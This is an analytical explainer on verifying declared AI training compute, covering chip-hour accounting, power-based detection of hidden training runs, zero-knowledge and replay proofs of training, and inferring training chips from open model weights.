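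## Can every chip-hour be accounted for?

The cloud company's bill for the example cluster would show that a customer had used 64.8 million chip-hours, but not what the chips had computed. To certify the third link, a verifier has to match those hours to declared workloads and see how many are left over. Scher and Thiergart say this compute accounting aims to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. By December 2026, researchers had tested parts of the method on single GPUs and in simulation, but not against a cheating operator in a working data centre.

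### A balance sheet for chip-hours

The basic calculation is

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified uses

Suppose the example cluster's owner declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Each chip then performs 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours. The owner also reports inference and idle time.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
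|---|---|
| Capacity (30,000 chips for 90 days) | 64.8 |
| Declared training run | 34.7 |
| Inference | 20.0 |
| Idle time | 5.0 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **5.1** |

At 40% utilisation, the remaining chip-hours could supply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rule forbids undeclared runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, that is too little for a violation, provided that every entry is correct.

Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation. They take the amount of material a plant held at the last stocktake, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they now measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes. The inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than these causes can explain.

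Large plants are the hardest to check, because the error grows with the amount of material. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Compute accounting has the same weakness. An error of 6%, which Dean and Larsen hope to reach with further measures, is 3.9 million chip-hours on the example cluster. On a cluster ten times as large, the same percentage error is 39 million chip-hours, enough for 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

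A plant can also measure its plutonium again. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear agency often responds to an unclear result by repeating the stocktake, which is slow and expensive. Nobody can recount last month's chip-hours, so the verifier's instruments must be in place while the chips are running. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, with sealed packaging and cameras to reveal tampering. The meters would show when each server was active, which makes the total number of chip-hours the easiest entry to check.

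### The utilisation error

The entry for the training run is less certain, because it depends on the utilisation the owner reports. If the chips really ran at 50%, each performed 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour and the declared run needed only 27.8 million chip-hours. The owner could still report 34.7 million and use the hidden 6.9 million for another run of about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the balance sheet. Together with the 5.1 million hours already unexplained, that would leave 12.0 million hours, enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than twice the limit, even though the balance sheet seemed to clear the owner.

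An error of this size is plausible. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. Training runs commonly reach about 50%.

The inference entry may be even less reliable. A chatbot service may keep its chips lightly loaded so that customers get fast replies. If inference on the example cluster averaged 10% utilisation, and the owner could have handled the same requests at 20%, then 10 million of the reported 20 million chip-hours could have been used for other work.

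A cautious verifier could assume that the owner ran everything efficiently. Under this approach, the declared operations account for

chip-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × highest plausible utilisation)

If utilisation is assumed to be 50%, the example run accounts for 27.8 million chip-hours, and the remainder rises to 12.0 million. The owner then gains nothing by understating its utilisation. But an honest owner that achieved 40% would have the same remainder and would look guilty.

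Baker and colleagues would avoid such false alarms by basing the assumed figure on what engineers have achieved with similar workloads and clusters, or on a detailed model of how the workload runs. The verifier could also help a less skilled owner reach that figure. If the two were rivals, the verifier would be giving away technical knowledge, but the owner's gain would be limited because 50% is already common and 100% is the theoretical maximum.

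### Operations that chips perform twice

Counting operations is also ambiguous because chips often repeat them. During training, a chip produces intermediate results as it processes a batch of examples, then uses them again to calculate how to adjust the weights. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, and fetching them can be slow, so training programs often discard some and recalculate them later.

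The repeated operations use time and electricity, but don't appear in the usual formula of six operations per parameter and token. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish *model FLOP*, which counts each operation once, from *hardware FLOP*, which counts every operation the chip performs. If the chip repeated two of the six operations, it would perform eight per parameter and token, and the declared run of 5 × 10²⁵ model FLOP would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP.

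A sensor beside the chip responds to hardware FLOP, which include recomputation, whereas the developer may declare model FLOP, which don't. A developer that claimed to have recomputed all intermediate results, but had stored them instead, could therefore pass off 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of other work as recomputation.

To close this gap, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. The verifier would estimate hardware FLOP from physical measurements and allow the developer only the agreed ratio. A ratio of one would rule out false claims about repetition but make training much less efficient, because developers would have to store every intermediate result. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, so the rule would have little effect on its efficiency.

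A developer might also declare the same job twice, or declare a program with calculations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier search for duplicate and near-duplicate jobs and require them to be rare. Software could look for calculations that don't affect a program's result, but Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of these checks.

The balance must also include non-AI work, such as a climate simulation. The owner could move this work to other kinds of chips. Otherwise, the verifier could rerun parts of it, as it would with AI training, or inspect the program if the owner has no secrets to protect.

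### Recognising a workload by its current

A verifier could check whether the physical pattern of each chip-hour matches the declared workload, rather than count operations. Kimpson tested this idea on a small scale using GPU current, and flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing forbidden training. The experiment used one Nvidia H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model.

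The monitor was trained on a reference recording of the current while the chip read prompts, generated replies and idled. Software divided the current into five-second windows and measured 25 features in each. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set a threshold that only 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceeded the threshold.

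This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheat might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying workloads by their power draw would probably be difficult if the adversary were a state, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record correctly labelled examples.

On a separate test day, Kimpson ran 192 episodes in which training shared the chip with declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already active when the training began.

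There is much less evidence on false alarms. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the one false alarm came during that time. The monitor ran for only 28 minutes while the chip was generating replies. It raised no alarm, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. On a large cluster, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run would affect thousands of chips at once, but a software update might do the same. Kimpson tested the method on only one chip.

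Other researchers have trained software on labelled examples of both training and inference. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from GPU current with 97% accuracy, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU using readings from the chips themselves. Both pairs also tested their software on disguises absent from the labelled examples. Against the hardest, detection fell to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with a second test. Kimpson did not include the disguise that caused the largest falls, or an operator that adjusted its methods to avoid the monitor.

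### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference is the weakest part of Kimpson's method, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier records the reference. Some faults in the reference are easy to notice. When Kimpson left out all idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

Other faults produce no warning. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, detection of the hardest disguised run fell to zero and false alarms did not increase. An honest mistake could have the same effect. When the recordings that set the threshold included idle time but the software had not learned to recognize idling, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

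Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. The properly calibrated monitor flagged all of the known training, while the one affected by the honest mistake flagged only 0.17%. But this test doesn't expose every fault. When the threshold recordings included 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run completely, so the test work must resemble what the operator might try to hide.

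Inspectors would also have to be present for the recording and repeat it over several days. A reference from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the windows on other days, even though the chip was doing the same kind of work.

Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip did non-AI work, and it flagged a training program that discarded every change to the weights. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

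### Looking for training at the building's meter

Attaching a sensor to each of 30,000 chips would be a large job. A simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests that one meter for the whole building could sometimes be enough.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to combine their results, about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

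The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency can fail. Kimpson and colleagues used an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides the recording into short frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the strongest path across the frames that avoids large jumps in frequency.

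The study used artificial recordings generated from a mathematical model because it had none from a real facility. In each simulation, either training or inference accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and small training jobs made up the rest. When the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, the algorithm detected at least 96% of the training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A search for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

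The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would still give one building about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a full day into a single test, with a target of one false alarm in 1,000 days. They also tested eight ways to hide training. The most effective hid it in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the day-long test caught 87% of the runs hidden this way. Longer monitoring wouldn't catch all the others, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't build up over time.

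In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, this concealment increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93%. If that held for large models, the 12.0 million hidden chip-hours in the earlier balance would achieve only as much as 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, instead of 2.2 × 10²⁵.

Other equipment and workloads, including some kinds of inference and the chips' own power controls, can produce a similar rhythm. Data centres may install batteries to protect the grid from rapid swings in power use, and the batteries could flatten the signal before it reached the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

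A greater limitation for compute accounting is that the algorithm detects training but doesn't measure how much there is. It suits a building that declares only inference. The example cluster has a declared training run, so its power draw would show a training rhythm whether or not the owner was hiding another run. Kimpson and colleagues say that working out which run a rhythm belongs to, and how large that run is, would require measuring total energy.

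### Why energy is a poor measure of computation

Every operation uses some energy, but the amount varies so widely that it is hard to use an electricity meter to put an upper limit on how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending mainly on the format of the numbers. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The same reading on a meter outside the chip could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

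Suppose the declared work used 1.10 picojoules per operation. The verifier can't rule out an honest run that used 2.19, so it must accept a meter reading almost twice as high as the work really required. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that could fit into this gap:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in background energy] / energy per hidden operation

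Hidden work must fit within both the spare energy and the time that declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two sets the limit. A busier machine has more spare energy but less spare time. The most hidden work can fit when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity.

In that case, the limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the most computation the chip could do in the declared format. The limit can exceed one because some number formats run twice as fast as others. A real cheat may not be able to reach it. To find out how much a cheat could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of workloads that used the same total energy. One workload hid computation equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy.

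More information lowers the limit. The table applies Kimpson and colleagues' figures to the example cluster, whose peak capacity is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is only an illustration, because they did not calculate a limit for a whole facility.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, as a multiple of capacity | Example cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
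| Hidden work also uses the 16-bit format | 0.66 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared work rerun, hidden format unknown | 0.34 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared work rerun, hidden work uses the 16-bit format | 0.23 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared work rerun, with every other restriction except the 16-bit format | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

Kimpson and colleagues think that someone secretly training a leading model would very probably use a 16-bit format, so the second and fourth rows are most relevant to that case. The last three rows require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. No deployable method exists for checking clock speed from outside, and without that check, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about one. The last row also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads measured in the experiment.

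Even with these assumptions, the example owner could hide more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Total energy is therefore a poor substitute for counting chip-hours, though the pattern of power use over time can still help identify a workload.

### How far the experiments go

The two encouraging results are compatible with the discouraging one because current and power patterns can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing, while total energy gives only a loose limit on how much work it does. The settings also differ in how closely they resemble a real inspection.

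| Setting | What researchers found | What they have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs | Current reveals hidden training if the reference is sound, but total energy can leave a large hidden workload undetected | Large clusters, many different models, and operators that adapt to the monitor |
| Simulated data centre | One meter detects a large training run in a building that declares only inference | Whether real power use follows the simulation |
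| Working supercomputers | Power patterns identify jobs when the operator isn't hiding anything | Detection of a cheating operator |

Kimpson and colleagues could not check their simulation against measurements of real training on many GPUs or of whole facilities. They plan to measure many-GPU training with an external meter but did not yet have the hardware, and companies keep measurements from whole facilities private.

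On the example cluster, sensors might eventually confirm the 25 million chip-hours of inference and idle time. They would help much less with the 34.7 million chip-hours of declared training. A monitor for those hours would need reference data that included training, and Kimpson found that it could then accept other training too. When training made up just 7% of the reference data, the monitor flagged none of a separate training run. The utilisation error would therefore remain, and the verifier would have to reduce it by rerunning parts of the declared work and measuring how efficiently the chips can perform it.

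### What to do with an unexplained remainder

A remainder of 5.1 million chip-hours might come from faulty records, slow software or a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then concentrate its checks on the doubtful part of the cluster. If that doesn't explain the remainder, the two sides could allow the tests to reveal more information or let more people examine the declarations directly.

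The verifier also has to add up remainders over time. Four quarters with 5.1 million unexplained chip-hours each total about 20 million, enough for 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the measurements are unbiased, honest errors should sometimes raise the remainder and sometimes lower it, whereas hidden work always raises it. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage a government from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a large one.

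In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off the cluster during the investigation. This would stop any hidden run on those chips, but the owner would lose 720,000 chip-hours a day, worth about $1.4 million at the H100 rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use.

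## Can a declared run be shown to have produced the declared model?

Even if every chip-hour on a cluster has a declared use, the verifier still has to establish that the declared training run produced the declared model. By December 2026, researchers could certify training runs for models with up to about two billion parameters, using software on the developer's own machines. For models hundreds of times larger, they had designs but no working system.

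Suppose the 30,000-chip cluster spends all 90 days on a single run that updates a 500-billion-parameter model 100,000 times, or about once every 78 seconds.

### Repeating parts of the run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the first well-known way to spot-check a training transcript. The verifier picks a few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at random and repeats the training from each one to the next. Other researchers later found ways to forge these transcripts.

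This kind of replay takes a lot of compute for a large model, though Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, say it needs little compared with cryptographic proofs. If the developer in the example saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, each interval would represent 648,000 chip-hours, and an auditor with 3,000 similar chips would need nine days to repeat one. If the developer had forged ten of the intervals, repeating five at random would catch a forgery only about 42% of the time.

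The auditor's result also won't match the checkpoint exactly, because different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. A computer that rounded to three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it worked from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the two fours first. Real chips keep more digits, but a training run involves far more additions and each update builds on the last, so the differences can accumulate. The auditor therefore has to accept some mismatch, which a forger could exploit.

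To remove these differences, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the developer calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and regularly round the results. This hides most of the disagreement between machines, but when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, one machine may round it up and another down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor copies those choices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this still requires an outside auditor who can repeat the training.

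Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for a way to check the training data without so much repetition. A language model does slightly better for a while on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should do slightly better on the data the developer says came immediately before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that this pattern can appear even if the developer also trained on something else, so the test rarely detects added data. This is a serious weakness for tracing compute, because training on extra data uses extra chip-hours.

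*Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as an open question how to design partial repetition so that it gives strong guarantees when machines produce slightly different results and the developer may be cheating.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

An auditor who repeats training needs the weights and the data, which a developer may refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) states that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the calculation. It also notes that people often use "zero-knowledge" loosely for any short proof of a calculation, even one that hides nothing.

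*Sable* (2026) describes a system for proving inference, but its main proof is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model, so the current version suits only models whose weights are already public.

Xia and colleagues explain the main steps in proving a neural network's work:

1. The developer rewrites the calculation as a large set of equations in whole-number arithmetic.
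2. It commits to the weights and the intermediate results, so it can't change them later.
3. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, the verifier sends random challenges that a developer with a wrong total is very unlikely to answer correctly. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.
4. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in an agreed table.

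The proof is valid only if all the equations hold. The verifier learns that they hold, but doesn't learn the weights or the intermediate results. In most existing systems, the verifier must know the model's architecture, which companies may also consider secret.

### Proving every update or testing the final model

One kind of proof covers the whole training process. The developer commits to the starting weights, the data and the final weights, then proves that each update followed the declared procedure, from running the model on a batch of data to adjusting the weights. These proofs can be combined into a single certificate.

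This kind of proof can help verify how much compute a run used. In the example, suppose the model trains on 30 trillion tokens, or 300 million per update. By the usual formula, each update takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 100,000 updates take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer secretly made another 50,000 updates, the final weights would be different, and a proof covering only the first 100,000 would not match them.

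The compute total is correct only if the starting weights were untrained. A developer could train a model in secret, declare the result as its starting weights and then prove every later update honestly. The verifier should require either random starting weights that it can regenerate or a certificate for the earlier model. Synthetic data creates a similar gap, because the proof takes the text as an input and omits the compute that another model used to write it.

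The other kind of proof ignores the training process and tests the finished model. zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, works this way:

1. The auditor chooses a test, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the final weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the text, so the developer can't adapt the model to it.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

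Proving the score takes the same time whether the model had a thousand updates or a million. That makes the method practical, but also means it can't show how much compute the developer used. If two models reached the same score, one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 10²⁶, their proofs would be equally valid. An auditor could still use the score to question a declaration, since a model that performs far worse than others of the same declared size may be a decoy.

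### What the proofs cost

Proving every update is slow. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take almost three years. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update in less than a second, but for a network with only ten million parameters, and the model in the example is 50,000 times larger.

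Researchers have proved updates to much larger language models by limiting what the training can change. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving an update takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. Proving one such update for a seven-billion-parameter model also takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, according to Xia and colleagues, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

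FlashProve shows how far proofs of inference have come. Its overhead is about 72 times, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested, Help Net Security reports. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

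If training proofs had the same 72-fold overhead, the example cluster would need nearly 18 years to prove its 90-day run. FlashProve also commits to the weights only once, whereas training changes them at every update. Committing to every update might be manageable, since at 39 minutes per commitment, about 30 machines like the test machine could take turns and keep up with an update every 78 seconds. Proving the calculations that adjust the weights would be harder, and FlashProve doesn't attempt it.

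In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite a far higher estimate for training from Baker and colleagues, who put the compute needed for a proof at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. At that rate, the example cluster would take more than 120,000 years to prove its run.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time or cost | Status |
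|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every update | VGG-11 | 15 minutes per update | Built |
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning update | 13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes per update | Built |
| zkLLMPoT | Score of the final model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | Prototype |
| FlashProve | One reply | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times ordinary inference | Prototype |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled training steps | 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters (target) | Training costs 2–10% more (estimate) | Designed |

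The times come from different hardware and security levels, so they show only rough differences in scale. The zkLLMPoT figure is also incomplete because Liang and colleagues timed only the main operations. They used a 512-token passage and a version of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the same operations took 41 to 59 seconds.

Proofs are requiring less computation, at least for inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk on how work over the previous two years made real-time proofs of inference for leading models increasingly plausible. It also mentions two research groups that want to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of compute used in training. One is the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, where Peigné-Lefebvre works.

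### A design for the largest models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proofs of training are slow because researchers try to prove too much of the calculation and use the wrong kind of arithmetic. Existing systems convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This may be acceptable for inference, but a verifier of training wants to know that particular chips performed a particular sequence of operations.

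Their design combines commitments, network taps and proofs of random samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model's architecture, the data and the starting weights. A "genesis proof" ties these to the physical cluster.
2. During training, the chips calculate fingerprints of six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every update. The developer links these in a chain, so it can't replace an earlier one without breaking the later links.
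3. Taps on the cables between servers separately fingerprint the traffic.
4. The auditor picks an update. The developer loads the weights it had at that point and repeats the update on its own chips.
5. A proof system checks that the repeated results match both sets of fingerprints. It then tests a random sample of the calculations, using the same arithmetic as the chips.

The taps are needed because the developer produces all the other evidence and could otherwise invent a consistent set of fingerprints for calculations that no chip had performed. The design also keeps the architecture secret, unlike most earlier systems. A developer could prove during the run that its total compute was still below a legal threshold.

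Repeating an update exactly requires the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training by 1.6–8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They expect the fingerprints to add another 0.5–1.5%. Together, these would add about $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model.

The gap between the 2–10% figure and the estimate of 500,000 times is smaller than it looks, because the 2–10% includes only the slowdown in training, not the computation needed to generate the proofs. The proofs are also for samples, so they show only that widespread cheating is unlikely.

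The estimate also leaves out a common way of training large models, which splits the calculations in each layer among several chips. Forcing a fixed order on the traffic between those chips currently reduces its bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss, but haven't built it.

Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. The design keeps the weights from the last 100 updates, which would take about 100 terabytes for the model in the example and cover a little over two hours of training. For the auditor to check anything older, the developer would have to keep far more data or repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint. A verifier that asked questions weeks later, as in Cankaya's design, would depend on such checkpoints.

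Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. These are large omissions because many leading models use the first two. The taps also can't capture traffic inside a server. But pre-training is a sensible place to start because every later version of a model depends on it.

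### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses, released in September 2026, is closer to practical use. Liu and Sharma designed it for scientists who want to show that their published results are honest. It produces a certificate that the model came from the declared data and procedure, with no undeclared updates.

The system writes a signed record of each update. The record contains a fingerprint of the data and short summaries of the weights and the training program's internal state before and after the update. Each record depends on the previous one, so the developer can't remove or alter a record without breaking the sequence. The system also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result.

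Fingerprinting all the weights at every update would be slow, so the summary combines them into a smaller set of numbers and fingerprints those. Someone cheating could leave the summary unchanged only by changing many weights in a coordinated way, which the random repeats are more likely to catch.

If the system repeated 1% of updates, it would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 300 of them. In the example, those updates would contain about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a small fraction of the EU's threshold. The system would have only a 1% chance of catching a single false update. That is acceptable for compute accounting, since one update uses very little compute, but a false update might matter more to someone looking for a hidden change in the model's behaviour.

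Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including in runs spread across several machines. They also tested it against deliberate attempts to cheat. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A 19% slowdown would add 17 days to the 90-day run, though nobody has measured the overhead at that scale.

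The verifier can ask whether the developer used a particular piece of data. If the training data is open, the verifier can also check a claim that the developer left certain data out. If only the weights are open, the system protects against the secret use of extra data but not against false claims of omission. Developers can keep extra data private, but the certificate shows that they used it.

The certificate depends heavily on trust in one program. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer may control the training code, data, memory and storage, but can't copy, alter or imitate a small program that signs the records. In the practical version, that program runs on the developer's machines and is protected only by obfuscation, which makes its code very hard to understand. The formal security argument also allows for a cryptographic proof instead of obfuscation, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation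 for speed.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for a scientific leaderboard, where a cheat gains a little prestige, but a government trying to hide a large training run could have a team of specialists spend months trying to break the program. If they succeeded, they could sign any record they liked. The verifier also needs the full starting weights, which a company may not want to disclose. An auditing environment could keep them private, but only if the two sides had already agreed to build one.

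A developer could also certify one model honestly and use another in its products. FlashProve could expose this swap in the replies customers receive, but it could not expose a model that the developer used only internally.

### What published weights reveal about chips

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined the weights of open models from several Chinese companies to infer which chips had created them. He found patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence.

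Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most common training software, divides this job among many small workers on the GPU, and the number of workers depends on the type of chip. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81.

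Training changes most of a model's initial weights, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for one that reproduced the surviving weights, then tested the best matches on weights he had left out of the search. By his calculation, the strongest match likely to arise by chance would be about 8 standard deviations from the average, while the six models' strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

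He also repeated the process on real chips. An Nvidia B300, from the Blackwell generation, exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had chosen from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an older H100 could not. The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that another 16 rows were very similar and that training had partly changed the other eight. For the earlier DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

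The best evidence for the method is a test on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. The method was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. But the sample is small, and a method that was wrong 12% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. These developers also had no reason to disguise their chips.

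Outside checks are limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he hasn't named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the public code included data for only five sets of weights.

The method works only on open weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes, and depends on the training software. It identifies only the family of chips, since the Blackwell B200 and B300 share one pattern and the H100, H200 and H800 share another. Someone could also set up AMD's MI300X to imitate the Blackwell layout. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

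A more basic limit is that the pattern comes only from the chip that created the starting weights. Creating them is a tiny part of a training run, and a developer could do it on one chip and then train on thousands of another type. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the report as saying that the evidence "supports, without proving," the inference that Blackwell chips were also used for training. Now that the method is public, a developer that wanted to hide which chips it used could create the starting weights on an older chip or overwrite the surviving values.

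The weights also don't show where the chips were or who held them. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese developers may have used chips in data centres abroad, so the patterns don't establish that anyone smuggled chips or broke export rules. DePue's group estimated that the five largest runs may have used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but says it isn't confident in these figures, which depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the weights.

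The technique is still useful for checking a declaration. If a developer says a run used only H100s but the weights match a B300, the verifier has a contradiction to investigate. Developers often don't name their chips, as Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found in an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. A verifier could apply the same test to closed weights inside an auditing environment.

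Starting weights may also help establish a model's ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) introduces SeedPrint, a method that can distinguish models that differ only in their random starting weights, even after extensive training. If the method still works when someone deliberately disguises a model's origin, a verifier could use it to check whether a released model descends from the declared starting point.

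A related method identifies the chips that run a finished model, though those chips may have had no part in its training. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang et al. (2025) distinguished GPU types with 83.9–100% accuracy when they had access to the model's internals. With access only to its replies, they did up to three times better than random guessing.

### What each method certifies

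The table assumes that each method works as its designers intend. A dash means that the method provides no direct evidence.

| Method | Data | Procedure | Compute | Hardware | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled intervals | In those intervals | In those intervals | Estimate from the declared updates | – | Approximate match |
| Training-data tests | Declared data, but weak on additions | – | – | – | – |
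| Proof of every update | Yes | Yes | Operations in the declared run | – | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | – | – | – | – | Their score on a test |
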